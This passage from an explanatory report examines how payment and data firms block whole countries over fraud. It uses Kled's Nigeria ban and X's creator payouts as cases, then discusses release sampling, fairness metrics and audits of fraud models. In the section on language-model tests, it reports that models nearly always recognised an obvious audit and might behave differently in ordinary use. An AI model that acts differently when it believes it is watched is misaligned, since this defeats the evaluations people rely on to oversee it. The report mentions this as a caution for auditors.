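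The test will often fail a country that deserves to pass. If the true fraud rate is 0.5%, there is only a 22% chance of seeing no fraud in 300 payments. A firm that sees one or two frauds should extend the sample before it gives up. At the same 0.5% rate, a sample of 2,000 payments would show about four times out of five that the rate is below 1%. If the rate were 2%, this larger test would cost about $2,000.

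Even a cheap test may not be worthwhile for a single firm if its competitors can use the results for free. Komiyama and Noda propose subsidising companies that hire from a little-known group, and ending the subsidy once there are enough data. In their model, the total subsidy hardly grows with the number of hires, because companies soon know enough to continue without it. Payment companies could similarly share the cost of testing a country that they all refuse.

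### Late labels and attackers

Cardholders may take a week or two months to notice a fraudulent payment. Manapat therefore leaves about 60 days between the last payments used to build a model and the day it goes into service. A release sample needs the same wait. If only half of the disputes have arrived after a month, a country with a fraud rate of 2% will appear to have a rate of 1%. A firm that reconsiders a block after a week will have almost no evidence, but if it waits for the evidence, it will keep refusing honest customers for at least two months.

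The payments also have to be independent, and ten payments by the same fraudster are not. Manapat's solution is to release or block each checkout session as a whole. For the test of 300 payments, the firm should go further and use 300 different customers, because otherwise a single gang could make a whole country look dangerous.

Fraudsters may also try to exploit the releases. If each session has a 5% chance of being released, somebody who starts 20 separate sessions has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. The firm can prevent this by making one random draw for each card or device and keeping the result, so that retrying doesn't help, though a fraudster with many cards and devices can still get some payments through. If fraudsters discover that the firm is releasing more payments from A, they may pretend to be there, and the sample will then overstate the fraud rate among real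 customers in A.

Limiting the size of released payments makes this less attractive. According to Manapat, a stolen card number costs between $5 and $20, and a fraudster who resells the goods gets about half their value. At $10 each, 100 cards cost $1,000. If the firm releases five of the payments and limits each to $100, the fraudster gets only $250 for the goods. To break even, the fraudster would need the five purchases to be worth at least $400 each. But a sample of payments under $100 doesn't show how risky larger ones from A would be, so the firm would have to raise the limit gradually as good results came in.

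## Answering an attack without shutting out a country

During an attack, a firm has to act within hours, but the chargebacks that would show who was honest can take two months to arrive. Staff may see thousands of new accounts or forged documents, many of them apparently from one country. A rule that blocks the whole country takes a minute to write, while a narrower rule takes longer because someone first has to work out what the attackers have in common. Firms are therefore especially likely to shut out a country during an attack, and afterwards nobody may be responsible for lifting the block.

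### Kled's ban on Nigeria

Kled is an American app that pays people for photos and videos and sells them as training data for AI models. According to Kled's help page, users can upload files from an iPhone or copy them from services like Google Drive, and can withdraw their earnings once they reach $25. The company claims that about 200,000 people upload three million files a day (Sakwa, *Data Startup Kled Flees Nigeria After 95% of Uploads Flagged as Fraudulent*, 2026).

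On 4 May 2026, about four months after Kled left its test phase, its founder, Avi Patel, announced on X that the company had removed the app from the Nigerian app store and "IP banned the entire region". TVC News quotes most of the post. Patel put the fraud rate in Nigeria at about 95%, compared with less than 10% in Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines, which had many more users. He said people in Nigeria were uploading black screens, duplicate photos, and pictures from the internet or from AI image generators. Over the weekend, Kled's identity checks had also received thousands of forged Japanese passports and identity cards with Nigerians' photographs on them, which Patel called "the final straw". He wrote that a startup couldn't afford to handle so much useless data, and that the ban was temporary while Kled improved its fraud detection. Pluboard's *Data startup Kled exits Nigeria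 citing widespread fraud and fake IDs* (2026) quotes a part of the post in which he called the fraud system "fast to catch" such uploads but said the schemes were getting too complex.

Some of the figures changed. Patel later said that 94.2% of a sample of 10 million Nigerian uploads was fraudulent, according to *Amid a sudden Nigerian ban, Kled AI is accused* (2026), which the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted. He also wrote in a follow-up that "over 500" forged Japanese documents had arrived in 48 hours, rather than thousands. Investors King (2026) noted that Kled did not disclose how many Nigerians the ban affected. The usual figure of about 25,000 users comes from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, which Advocate's *Kled AI suspends Nigerian operations due to fraud allegations* (2026) cites.

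It isn't clear when the ban began. News reports give the date as 4 May, but Patel complained in the post that whenever Kled posted anything, someone asked it to bring the region back. This suggests that at least some Nigerians had lost access earlier. If so, some of the forged passports may have been attempts to get around a block.

If Patel's figures are right, Kled had a serious problem. At a fraud rate of 94.2%, it had to process about 17 files for every usable one, compared with about 1.1 in the Philippines. It had raised only $9 million from investors. Like any firm in a small market, it had to weigh the fixed cost of better screening against what the country brought in.

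Critics mostly objected to the lack of evidence. MEXC's *Kled pulled its AI-training app from Nigeria* (2026), another repost, points out that Patel gave no method or outside check for the 95%, and argues that a company with fast fraud detection should have been able to act against the people responsible. It also blames Kled for rewarding volume in a country under economic pressure. West Africa Weekly's *Kled’s “Pay for Your Camera Roll” App Promises Quick Cash* makes a similar argument about the incentive to send in junk. Kled's help page says earnings depend on quality and training value, "not simply the number of files", but users may not have believed this or may have hoped that junk would get through. The incentive probably attracted abuse, but it doesn't explain why the rate was at least nine times as high in Nigeria as in the Philippines, unless Kled paid people differently in the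 two countries.

Nigerian digital-rights advocates accused Kled of breaking data-protection law. They said it had not registered with the national regulator, which is required of companies handling the data of more than 200 people, and that it kept processing the files of users who had failed its identity checks. Users also worried about unpaid balances and the identity documents they had handed over. Patel denied that Kled had come to harvest data and leave. He said the ban was operationally necessary, protected the trust of the AI companies that buy the data, and had nothing to do with race. Kled stayed open in the rest of Africa.

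*US Data Firm Blacklists Nigeria After Allegedly Paying Out Thousands of Dollars* (Enengedi, 2026) reports that other Nigerians agreed that people often abuse apps that pay for online work. Some suspected a publicity stunt. Patel said Kled hoped to return "when the time is right", but gave no date and no condition that Nigeria would have to meet. It is unclear whether Kled has since restored the service.

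### Counting uploads or counting people

Even if 94.2% of uploads were fraudulent, a much smaller share of users could have been fraudsters. Kled did not break down its figures by account. The table gives four hypothetical ways 25,000 users could have produced the same 10 million uploads. For simplicity, abusive accounts in these examples send only useless files and honest accounts send only good ones.

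| Abusive accounts | Useless files from each | Good files from each honest user | Honest users a country ban shuts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (1%) | 37,680 | 23 | 24,750 |
| 1,250 (5%) | 7,536 | 24 | 23,750 |
| 12,500 (50%) | 754 | 46 | 12,500 |
| 23,550 (94.2%) | 400 | 400 | 1,450 |

If 5% of accounts sent all the useless files, 95% of users were honest, and Kled would still have measured a fraud rate of 94.2%. The general relationship is

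odds that a file is useless = odds that an account is abusive × (files per abusive account ÷ files per honest account)

With 5% of accounts abusive, there is one abusive account for every 19 honest ones. Each abusive account sends about 309 times as many files as an honest one, so there are about 16 useless files for every useful one.

Uploading 7,536 files in four months, or about 63 a day, isn't remarkable on this app. Patel said that users worldwide had uploaded more than a billion files since the test phase, which is about 5,000 each for 200,000 people. Kled's other figure, three million files a day, gives about 1,800 each over four months. Somebody who copies black screens with a script could easily send more than either average.

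The identity-verification company Smile ID has found even more concentrated abuse elsewhere in Africa. In one month of 2025, a single group used 100 stolen faces in more than 160,000 attempts to pass identity checks at financial companies, according to TechCabal's *69% of Africa’s biometric fintech fraud is now AI-generated, says report*. Some identities appeared over 12,000 times, and another was used in more than 1,000 account registrations within 30 minutes. A company that counted faces instead of attempts would record 100 cases of fraud rather than more than 160,000, but the 100 people it counted would be victims of the fraud.

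This shows that one group can produce a very large number of cases, but not that most fraud works this way. Smile ID made over 200 million checks that year and rejected 22% for suspected fraud, or very roughly 3.7 million rejections a month. The group's attempts would be only about 4% of those. But on a platform with 25,000 users, a group of that size could account for nearly all of the fraud.

Abuse can also spread to many ordinary users. Techpoint Africa's *Nigerian creators are turning to rage-bait to cash in on X* (2026) reports that earlier this year people were selling courses, for as little as ₦3,000, on how to earn money from X by inflating engagement. If a similar guide to Kled was circulating in Nigeria, thousands of people could have followed it, and the lower rows of the table would be closer to the truth. Some people may also have sent useless files by accident, since uploading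 photos from a phone and then copying the same album from Google Drive creates duplicates, and most camera rolls contain pictures saved from the internet. But users in Malaysia should make the same mistakes.

Kled could largely settle the question with data it presumably already has. It could pick 300 Nigerian accounts at random, check 20 files from each and count the accounts that sent mostly junk. If 15 of the 300 did, the share among all Nigerian accounts would probably be between 3% and 8%. That result would rule out the possibility that most users were abusive, and Kled would have to check only 6,000 files to get it. It should also look for accounts that belong to the same person, since a few people could be running 1,250 accounts.

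Uploads are still the right unit for estimating storage and screening costs, which were Patel's main concern, but not for deciding whom to exclude. News coverage quickly blurred the distinction between uploads and users. Enengedi described the 95% as a share of "user activity", which a reader could easily take to mean users.

### X's payouts to creators abroad

The social network X tried both regional and individual measures against people who game its payments. X pays creators when paying subscribers view their posts. The rate was about $8.50 per million views before recent cuts, according to a Techpoint Africa article. In February 2026, according to the same article, X froze payouts to Nigerian creators it suspected of manipulating engagement. Many who had expected hundreds of dollars received nothing. It is not publicly known how many accounts X froze or how many of those had manipulated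 engagement.

On 25 March, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that views from a creator's home region would count for more in its revenue sharing from the next day. X wanted to encourage posts for local readers and discourage people from "gaming the attention" of American and Japanese users. It did have a problem with foreign accounts posing as Americans. A feature it introduced in late 2025 revealed dozens of popular ones, in countries including India, Kenya and Nigeria, according to Engadget's *X is changing its revenue-sharing policy* (2026). When a user objected that some countries had hardly any users, Bier suggested writing about daily life there. He added that creators could still comment on American politics, but "We just won't send money overseas for that content."

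The plan would also have cut the pay of creators who weren't pretending to be anyone. If foreign views counted for a quarter as much as local ones, a football writer in Lagos with 80% of her readers abroad would earn 60% less for the same number of views, while an American with 80% of his readers at home would lose only 15%. (X did not publish the actual weights.) Ahene reports in *Elon Musk Halts X Plan to Prioritize Local Impressions* that creators who wrote about sport, fashion or technology for readers around the world made this objection. Within hours, Musk, who owns X, paused the plan "until further consideration".

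X then focused on what accounts post. On 12 April, Bier announced that X would cut payouts by 60% for accounts that mainly repost other people's material, and permanently reduce payouts for accounts that habitually put "BREAKING" or similar bait on their posts. Earlier in the year, X had introduced a 90-day suspension of payouts for accounts that post misleading AI-made content about war without disclosing that it was made with AI.

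These rules may still affect more creators in Nigeria than elsewhere if more creators there repost videos for money. But a creator in Lagos who writes her own posts can keep her full pay. Under the March plan, she would have needed more local readers to do that. The permanent deduction is harder to defend than the 90-day suspension, because it stays in place even if the creator stops posting bait.

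### Limiting what attackers can earn

X's April rules let people keep posting and affected only what X paid them. A firm under attack should usually start the same way, by limiting money or volume, because this reduces the attacker's profit immediately and is easy to reverse. If the limit is a mistake, an honest user waits a few days for a payment instead of losing an account.

The obvious time for Kled to check an account is at the first withdrawal, which users can make only after earning $25. Kled could check 20 random files from the account and hold the payment if four or more are useless. An account with half its files useless would pass about once in 800 attempts. An honest user with many files, 5% of them accidental duplicates, would fail about 1.6% of the time, and a member of staff could then review the rest of that user's files.

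This wouldn't reduce the cost of storing and screening junk before anyone withdraws money. To reduce that, Kled could accept only 100 files from each new account until it has checked some of them. In the case where 1,250 accounts sent all the junk, they could send only 125,000 junk files in total. The honest users, who average 24 files each, could still send all 580,000 of theirs if no user has more than 100. The fraud rate would drop from 94.2% to about 18%, and the total from 10 million files to about 700,000.

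The limit would also help Kled tell whether many accounts or only a few were behind the attack. If 94.2% of accounts were abusive and every account sent 400 files, a limit of 100 would cut the number of files by three-quarters but leave the fraud rate at 94.2%. A sharp fall in the rate would therefore suggest that a few accounts were responsible. Kled would have to watch for new accounts, though, since an abuser could get around the limit by opening 75 of them.

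Holding payouts is hard on people who need the money, such as a freelancer who may have rent to pay. PayPal held Precious's $380 for about three weeks. A firm can reduce the harm by releasing part of each payment at once, setting a deadline for releasing or refusing the rest, and exempting people whose work it has already checked. It should also apply the limit to similar accounts in every country. If Kled had limited only new accounts in Nigeria, the people with forged Japanese passports would have had another reason to claim to be Japanese.

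### Blocking what the accounts share

The limits give staff time to look for what the abusive accounts have in common. They may share a phone, a cryptocurrency wallet for payouts, or a template for forged documents. Forged passports from the same source are likely to repeat details that would differ on real ones, such as the background of the photograph, a document number or the position of the text. Once staff find such a detail, they can reject every document that has it, whatever country the sender appears to be in.

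A rule of this kind can be almost as short as a country ban. Refusing more than three registrations a day with the same face would have stopped over 99% of the 1,000 registrations that Smile ID saw in half an hour. Identical black screens are also easy to catch, because software can reduce each file to a short code and compare the codes. If the app did this on the user's phone, Kled wouldn't have to receive the duplicates.

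Smile ID's own figures suggest that information from the device is valuable. In 2025, it stopped nearly 90% of suspicious verifications with software built into its clients' apps, up from 15% in 2023. This software can detect, for example, a fake camera feed that plays a prepared video, which a company can't see if it receives only the finished selfie. Smile ID sells the software, and part of the increase may only mean that more clients installed it. Large firms reject accounts individually on an enormous scale. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that the company blocked more than 1.1 billion fraudulent account creations in 2025. A startup without Apple's resources can still buy some of the same kinds of checks.

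Blocking a group of linked accounts can also hurt honest people. A family may share a phone, and many customers may use the same computer at an internet café. Thousands of strangers may share an internet address in Nigeria, so an address alone is a poor reason to link accounts. Staff should look for at least two links that are unlikely to occur together by chance, such as the same device and the same payout wallet. If a gang registers with a stolen photograph of someone's face, staff should block the device and the documents but leave the real owner of the face a way to register. Otherwise the victim won't be able to open an account anywhere.

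### When a country block is defensible

A temporary country block can be justified if losses are mounting quickly, most of them really come from that country, and no narrower measure will work in time. Suppose an attack costs a firm $5,000 an hour. Blocking one country would stop 80% of it, but would also stop 1,000 good payments an hour, each earning the firm $1 in fees. The block would save $4,000 an hour and lose $1,000 in fees, leaving the firm $3,000 better off. Leaving aside the harm to victims of fraud, the block is worthwhile as long as refusing a good payment does the customer less than $3 of harm.

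Twelve hours later, staff have blocked the devices behind the attack and losses are down to $500 an hour. The country block now saves at most $400 an hour and still loses the firm $1,000 an hour in fees. Lifting it would make financial sense even if the firm cared nothing about the people it was refusing. The block also becomes less worthwhile if the attackers rent internet addresses in other countries. Once it stops only 20% of a $5,000-an-hour attack, it saves just the $1,000 an hour that it loses in fees.

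Kled's ban may have had this weakness from the start. Someone who had forged a Japanese passport was already hiding their nationality, and could also rent a Japanese internet address to hide their own. An honest user who had registered with a Nigerian document would find it much harder to get back in.

A block should end automatically unless someone renews it, because the case for it can disappear within hours. If it expires after 72 hours, for instance, service returns even if everyone forgets about the rule. PayPal reportedly described its 2004 block as temporary, too. Smile ID told Condia in 2023 that countries' fraud rates "move up and down" with new products, services and regulations. A rate that Kled measured between January and May may therefore be a poor guide to fraud in Nigeria in December.

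The rule also needs a named owner who must justify each renewal in writing. Fraud staff see every loss they fail to stop but rarely hear from the customers they refuse. The owner should therefore get daily counts of both fraud and people refused, and should not be judged on fraud losses alone.

Before the block starts, the owner should write down what would end it. Kled, for example, could reopen the app to 300 randomly chosen Nigerian users, limit their uploads, and lift the ban if fewer than 10% of them sent mostly junk. This is a small release sample that counts people rather than files. If the sample fails the test, the owner can publish the result and set a date for the next one.

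Even a justified block on a country should cover as little as possible. It can apply only to new accounts, or at least let existing customers withdraw what they have earned. Smile ID warns that some fraudsters open accounts months in advance and build up a normal-looking history before using them, so exempting every old account carries some risk. A daily limit on what each old account can do reduces that risk.

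Patel's figures, if accurate, would have justified pausing new accounts and uploads from Nigeria for a few days while Kled looked at who was sending the junk, but not locking out all its existing users there indefinitely.

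## Measuring who is wrongly blocked

Kled announced that about 95% of Nigerian uploads were fraudulent, but did not say how many honest Nigerians its checks had turned away before the ban. To measure this for its own model, a firm needs to run an audit that compares the model's decisions with the true outcomes, separately for each country.

### Choosing the groups

The auditor first has to decide what counts as a payment "from Nigeria". If a Nigerian student in Geneva pays with a Lagos bank card, grouping payments by internet address counts her as a customer in Switzerland, and grouping them by card counts her as a customer in Nigeria. The model may refuse her payment because the address and the card point to different countries, and neither grouping alone would reveal this. The auditor should therefore try several definitions of country and some combinations of them.

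Checking every combination by hand soon becomes impractical. *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) describes a program that checks every combination above a minimum size and measures how far its error rate is from the overall rate. The paper applies the program to COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. COMPAS wrongly rated as high-risk 9% of all the people who didn't reoffend, but 68% of those who were men under 25 with more than three earlier offences.

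A fraud team could search card countries and phone prefixes in the same way, but testing many groups produces false alarms. If the model treats 200 countries identically, about ten of them will still look different at the usual 5% significance level. The auditor should check any group that looks different again on new data.

### Outcomes and error margins

The auditor also has to know which blocked payments were honest, and the best source for this is a release sample. Suppose a firm scores 100,000 payments from each of two invented countries, A and B. Fraud makes up 2% of payments in A and 0.2% in B. In both countries, the firm's model catches 90% of fraud and wrongly blocks 1% of honest payments.

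| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest payments | 98,000 | 99,800 |
| Fraudulent payments | 2,000 | 200 |
| Honest payments blocked | 980 | 998 |
| Fraudulent payments blocked | 1,800 | 180 |
| Wrongful-block rate (share of honest payments blocked) | 1% | 1% |
| Recall (share of fraud blocked) | 90% | 90% |
| Precision (share of blocks that are correct) | 65% | 15% |

The firm doesn't see these totals directly. In A, the model marks 2,780 payments for blocking. If the firm releases 5% of them, or 139, and 49 turn out to be honest, each of the 49 represents 20 payments, so the firm estimates 980 wrongful blocks. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the wrongful-block rate is about 0.8% to 1.2%. The auditor would notice if the rate in A were double that in B, but could easily miss a rate that was a fifth higher. In a country with only 1,000 payments a month,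 the firm would release just one or two a month, so it would have to release a larger share or combine many months.

To test calibration, the auditor groups payments with similar scores, separately for A and B, and checks whether the share of fraud in each group matches the score.

The wrongful-block rate also depends on which people it is divided by. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) divides wrongful flags by everyone in the group instead of only its honest members. For A, this gives 0.98% instead of 1%. But if 94.2% of a group's cases are fraudulent, as Kled's founder said of Nigerian uploads, a firm that blocked every honest case would have a rate of only 5.8% instead of 100%. The paper does offer a useful method for firms that don't record nationality, which counts each person towards each group according to the probability that they belong to it and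 compares the groups using encrypted data.

### Why the measures conflict

The model has the same wrongful-block rate in both countries, but its precision is much lower in B, where 85% of the payments it blocks are honest. The firm could equalise precision by lowering it to 15% in A, but to catch as much fraud as before it would have to block 9,980 honest payments there, about 10% of all honest payments in A. It could instead raise precision in B to 65% by cutting wrongful blocks there to 98, but it would need a better model to do this without missing more fraud.

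The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that this conflict follows from the definitions of the measures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains her result, which in the terms used here is

wrongful-block rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall

where p is the base rate. In A, p/(1 − p) is about ten times as high as in B. If precision and recall are the same in both countries, the wrongful-block rate in A must therefore be about ten times as high, whatever model the firm uses.

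Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result about scores in 2016. If the scores in a country are calibrated, their average equals the country's base rate. Let x be the average score of fraudulent payments and y the average score of honest ones. Then

p = px + (1 − p)y

and so

y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p)

If fraudulent payments score 0.5 on average in both countries, honest payments must average about 0.01 in A and 0.001 in B. Honest payments can have the same average score in both countries, and fraudulent payments can too, only if the countries have equal fraud rates or the model never makes a mistake.

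Equalising one measure across groups can also leave people worse off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example in which the same cut-off produces false-positive rates of 26.7% in one group and 9.3% in another. Lowering the cut-off for the second group raises its rate to 26.9%. The rates are now almost equal, but nobody in the first group is better off, and nearly three times as many innocent people in the second group are flagged. An auditor should therefore report both groups' rates as well as the gap between them.

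Different measures matter to different people. The wrongful-block rate is an honest customer's chance of being refused, and recall determines how many victims the firm protects. Precision matters to staff who investigate blocked cases, and to other companies that treat a block as evidence against someone. Calibration lets a firm apply one cut-off to everybody. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests choosing a measure according to the consequences of a mistake. Equal rates of missed cases may matter most if a flag only leads to a second look, but equal false-positive rates matter most if it leads to detention. A refused payment is much less serious than detention, but in both cases the mistake harms an innocent person, so the wrongful-block rate is the best main measure for detecting a collective penalty.

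Calibration is a poor measure of who is wrongly blocked. In the earlier example in which fraudsters learned to imitate normal customers, the firm's scores were perfectly calibrated in both countries, yet the firm blocked every honest payment from A and none from B.

### A separate cut-off for each country

*Multiple Attribute Fairness* (Meghanath, Ravindran and colleagues, 2022) treats country as a sensitive attribute, as other researchers treat race or sex. The Adobe team used a private dataset of online transactions, with at least 10,000 from each country. Their fraud model did not receive country as an input, but its rates of wrongful blocks and missed fraud differed considerably between countries.

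They argue against requiring a firm to accept the same share of payments from every country. True fraud rates in their data varied widely, so a firm that did this would either let in many fraudsters or refuse many genuine customers. The example with A and B supports their argument. The model blocks 2.8% of payments from A and 1.2% from B. To block 2.8% in B as well, the firm would have to refuse about 1,600 more payments, of which at most 20 could be fraudulent. If it instead blocked only 1.2% in A, it would let through at least 822 frauds there, up from 200.

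The researchers also consider it impractical to equalise error rates exactly, because traffic and fraud patterns change every day. Their looser rule is that each country's rates must be within two standard deviations of the average across countries. A program tries a range of cut-offs, for example from 0.60 to 0.90 in steps of 0.01, and calculates each country's error rates at each one. It discards cut-offs that give a country an unusually high error rate, then picks the remaining one that best balances wrongful blocks against missed fraud. It repeats this until every country meets the rule.

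After the adjustment, the wrongful-block rates for the most common country and for all the others together were both around 0.1%, within 0.01 percentage points of each other. An established method for equalising error rates blocked roughly ten times as many honest payments, with both rates at around 1% and a gap of about 0.1 percentage points between them. Both methods missed a broadly similar share of fraud, but with the new method that share still differed between the two groups, at 25% and 35%.

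These are good results, but the rule is loose enough to allow a collective penalty. Suppose a firm blocks everyone from five of 20 countries and 1% of honest people from the other 15. The average wrongful-block rate is about 26% and the standard deviation about 43 percentage points, so the upper limit is over 100% and all five bans satisfy the rule. Meghanath and colleagues also do not explain how they learned the outcomes of payments that an earlier system had blocked. When they combine country with other attributes, they accept groups of as few as 100 transactions. At a wrongful-block rate of 0.1%, a group that small would usually contain no wrongful blocks.

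A firm that uses separate cut-offs to equalise wrongful-block rates will accept riskier payments from A than from B, and so make less money than it would with one cut-off for both. Separate cut-offs can still be the right choice if a refusal does more harm in A, for instance because other companies refuse the same people.

*Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) trains a system to decide which card payments to check, and compares how it treats customers from different continents. Like earlier work, it concludes that fairness criteria for fraud have to allow for different fraud rates. But a continent is a very coarse group, so a reasonable average for Africa could hide a complete block on Nigeria.

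### Finding the cause of a gap

When wrongful-block rates differ between countries, the auditor should first check whether a written rule about a country causes the difference. If not, the model may be using the country itself or a close proxy, or it may be misclassifying honest behaviour that is common there.

Akindahunsi, who builds fraud-detection systems for money-transfer companies, reports in BusinessDay that one platform's false-positive rate was 11.2% for transfers from Britain to Nigeria and 5.1% for transfers to Poland. People sending money to Poland typically sent about £220 once a month, often on a Friday after payday. Those sending to Nigeria averaged £450 and might pay a son's rent, a sister's hospital bill and a nephew's school fees in the same week. The system compared both with worldwide norms, so the Nigerian pattern looked suspicious. Akindahunsi also describes a case from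 a year ago in which a nurse in Britain missed the deadline for her daughter's tuition in Lagos because her provider held £800 for three days.

Akindahunsi addressed this by comparing each transfer with what is normal on its route. The false-positive rate for Nigeria fell to 4.1%, while the share of fraud caught rose from 82% to 93%. Changing only the cut-off would have improved one of these figures and worsened the other, so the improvement in both suggests that the signals had become more informative. At the 1.2% fraud rate Akindahunsi gives for this route, about 8% of blocks would have been correct before the change and about 22% after. Akindahunsi doesn't name the platform or give sample sizes, and has an interest in the method's success, so the numbers need confirmation.

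*Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues, 2026) shows how to divide the effect of country into two parts. It compares how often a model flags transactions as possible money laundering with the sender's country set to, say, France and then to the United States.

total effect = direct effect + indirect effect

To measure the direct effect, they change the country from the United States to France but keep the sender's behaviour as it would be in the United States. To measure the indirect effect, they keep the country as France and change only the behaviour, to what it would be in France. They consider the direct effect unfair and the indirect effect potentially acceptable.

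Because banks keep such data secret, the researchers used about five million simulated transactions and added countries themselves, so their results don't describe real countries. They summarised each account's behaviour by the number and total value of its transactions. Of the three models tested, GNN-GIN gained most from the added information about country and behaviour, with its accuracy score rising from 0.20 to 0.42 out of 1. It also showed the largest direct effects of country. In one country with a laundering rate of 0.45%, against 0.10% in the United States, the direct effect was nearly six times the rate at which the model flagged American transactions. The most accurate model, GNN-PNA, scored 0.56 without the added information and 0.58 with it, and relied very little on country.

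The method helps find a model that relies on country alone, but flags based on behaviour can also be unfair. In Akindahunsi's account, much of the problem came from treating ordinary family payments as suspicious. An auditor who checked only for direct effects of country could have missed this.

### Tests of language models

Some companies now use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to judge whether a message or customer is suspicious. In *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems*, Uduimoh, Yusuf and Osho (2026) tested six of these models on 150 messages. They wrote 66 of the messages to look like genuine alerts from Nigerian banks and payment apps such as GTBank and OPay, and a specialist in Nigerian financial security reviewed the labels.

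Without special instructions, Mistral Small called 85% of the genuine messages suspicious or fraudulent, and GPT-4o mini did so for 82%. A general instruction to classify messages responsibly reduced this to 45% and 39%. When the prompt instead named real Nigerian institutions and gave rules based on local fraud, both models flagged 48%. The task was possible, since Grok 3 Mini, given the same rules, flagged only 9% of genuine messages and missed 3% of scams.

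The test has no genuine messages from banks in other countries, so it can't show that the models flagged the messages because they were Nigerian. A cautious model might flag British bank alerts just as often. The six models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. But the evaluation cost less than $2.50, so a company could easily repeat it with current models and add messages from other countries.

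To isolate the effect of a person's origin, researchers can send a model identical cases that differ only in the name. Economists developed this method using job applications, according to the review of such tests in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). *MortarBench* (2026), which tests AI systems on mortgage applications, used it on seven models that had to identify bank transfers from abroad. The models labelled 16% of transfers from people with English names as foreign, but 74% of those from people with non-English names. Gemini, DeepSeek, Kimi and Claude labelled the transfer as foreign in all 120 cases with Arabic, Hindi or Mandarin names. A British citizen with an Arabic name could therefore face extra checks for foreign money after a transfer between two British accounts. Adding a framework around the models reduced the average gap from 58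 to 33 percentage points.

But Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no reliable effect of names in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent more than 40,000 requests to five models, and none of the 36 comparisons they planned in advance was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Their method detected artificial differences that they planted, so a weak method does not explain the result. The order of the candidates affected the choice as much as any demographic difference did.

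These findings are compatible, because the models had different tasks. A name may have no effect on how a model rates a loan application, yet still affect its guess about where money came from. If a company applies stricter rules to foreign transfers, a guess that the money came from abroad then penalises the customer. Companies should therefore test the model on the exact question they use it to answer. They should also be cautious about reassuring results, since Vohra and Ravikiran found that models nearly always recognised an obvious audit, and models might behave differently in ordinary use.

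A much larger study, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026), analysed 1.9 billion data points and found that language models favoured Western and wealthier countries over those of the Global South. Larger models showed more of this bias. The study was not about fraud, so whether the bias affects fraud decisions is still an open question.

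### How national fraud figures mislead

A firm that can't measure its own base rate for Nigeria may turn to national statistics. The main source is the Nigeria Inter-Bank Settlement System (NIBSS), which collects fraud reports from banks and other financial institutions. Its head, Premier Oiwoh, announced in January 2026 that fraud losses had fallen by 51% in 2025.

| Year | Reported cases | Losses | Losses per ₦1 million paid |
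|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 95,620 | ₦17.67 billion | ₦22 |
| 2024 | 70,111 | ₦52.26 billion | ₦49 |
| 2024 without the largest case | – | ₦21–22 billion | ₦20–21 |
| 2025 | 67,518 | ₦25.85 billion | ₦22 |

More than half of the 2024 total came from a single incident. In a document quoted by Nairametrics (2026), the central bank described it as an internal fraud of ₦30 billion, while Oiwoh put the loss at ₦31.1 billion. Excluding this case, losses rose by 16% to 22% in 2025. The value of electronic payments also grew, from ₦1.07 quadrillion to ₦1.2 quadrillion, according to EconoTimes' *Nigeria Payment Fraud Losses Fall 51%; CBN Sets Provider Security Rules* (2026), so losses excluding this case hardly changed as a share of payments. An analyst could use the same data to report that fraud had halved, risen by a fifth or stayed about the same.

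The reports are also incomplete. NIBSS's *2023 Annual Fraud Landscape* (2024) shows that only 60 of 163 institutions reported fraud that year, and that one bank supplied 52% of all cases. It lists a ₦22 billion incident, more than the year's total reported losses, and notes that institutions had not reported some of the major cases through NIBSS's portal. The number of institutions actively reporting then fell from 45 in the second quarter of 2024 to 34 at the end of 2025, according to The Issues Magazine's *Banks record 51% fall in fraud losses to N25.9 billion*. Part of the decline in cases, including the earlier decline between 2021 and 2023, may therefore reflect less reporting.

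Such gaps make comparisons between countries unreliable. In 2023, NIBSS counted one fraud for every 118,000 transactions. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) gives a rate of about one in 10,000. The Irish rate is nearly 12 times the Nigerian one, which more likely reflects better reporting in Ireland and a different mix of payments than a greater risk of fraud there.

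An American shop could not use even complete domestic figures to judge how risky Nigerian customers are, because NIBSS mainly counts losses to customers of Nigerian institutions, not fraud with stolen American cards. The NIBSS report includes a chart of the foreign countries where customers of Nigerian banks were defrauded. The United States is at the top, with 486 cases in 2023, but the victims in those cases were the Nigerian banks' customers, not Americans defrauded by Nigerians.

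Domestic and cross-border fraud can also change at different speeds. Central Banking's *Payment fraud rose 27% in 2025, says Irish central bank* (2026) reports that the total value of payment fraud in Ireland rose by 27% that year, while fraud on payments leaving the European Economic Area grew by 54.8%. EconoTimes' *Nigeria's Payment Fraud Losses Fell 51% As Africa's Cybercrime Losses Rose* (2026) reports that Nigeria's domestic losses fell in the same year that, by INTERPOL's figures, losses from cybercrime, a broader category, rose across Africa from $192 million to $484 million. INTERPOL cautions that underreporting and different national methods make such figures hard to compare. A few hundred released payments would be more useful than any of these statistics for setting a cut-off or deciding whether to reopen a country.

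### Audits from outside the firm

Customers and researchers usually have no access to a firm's scores or release samples, but they can open matched accounts in several countries and try to buy the same item from each. Ten refusals out of ten in one country and none out of ten in another would be strong evidence of a ban. Smaller differences take far more tests to detect. A researcher would need about 2,300 test payments from each country to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between wrongful-block rates of 2% in A and 1% in B.

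Test accounts can also look fraudulent because they are new, have no purchase history and may belong to one person using connections in several countries. A company might therefore refuse them for reasons unrelated to nationality. Asking real residents to use their own accounts and cards avoids much of this problem, but leaves out people whom banks or payment companies have already refused. With either method, researchers see only the decision, not the score or the reason.

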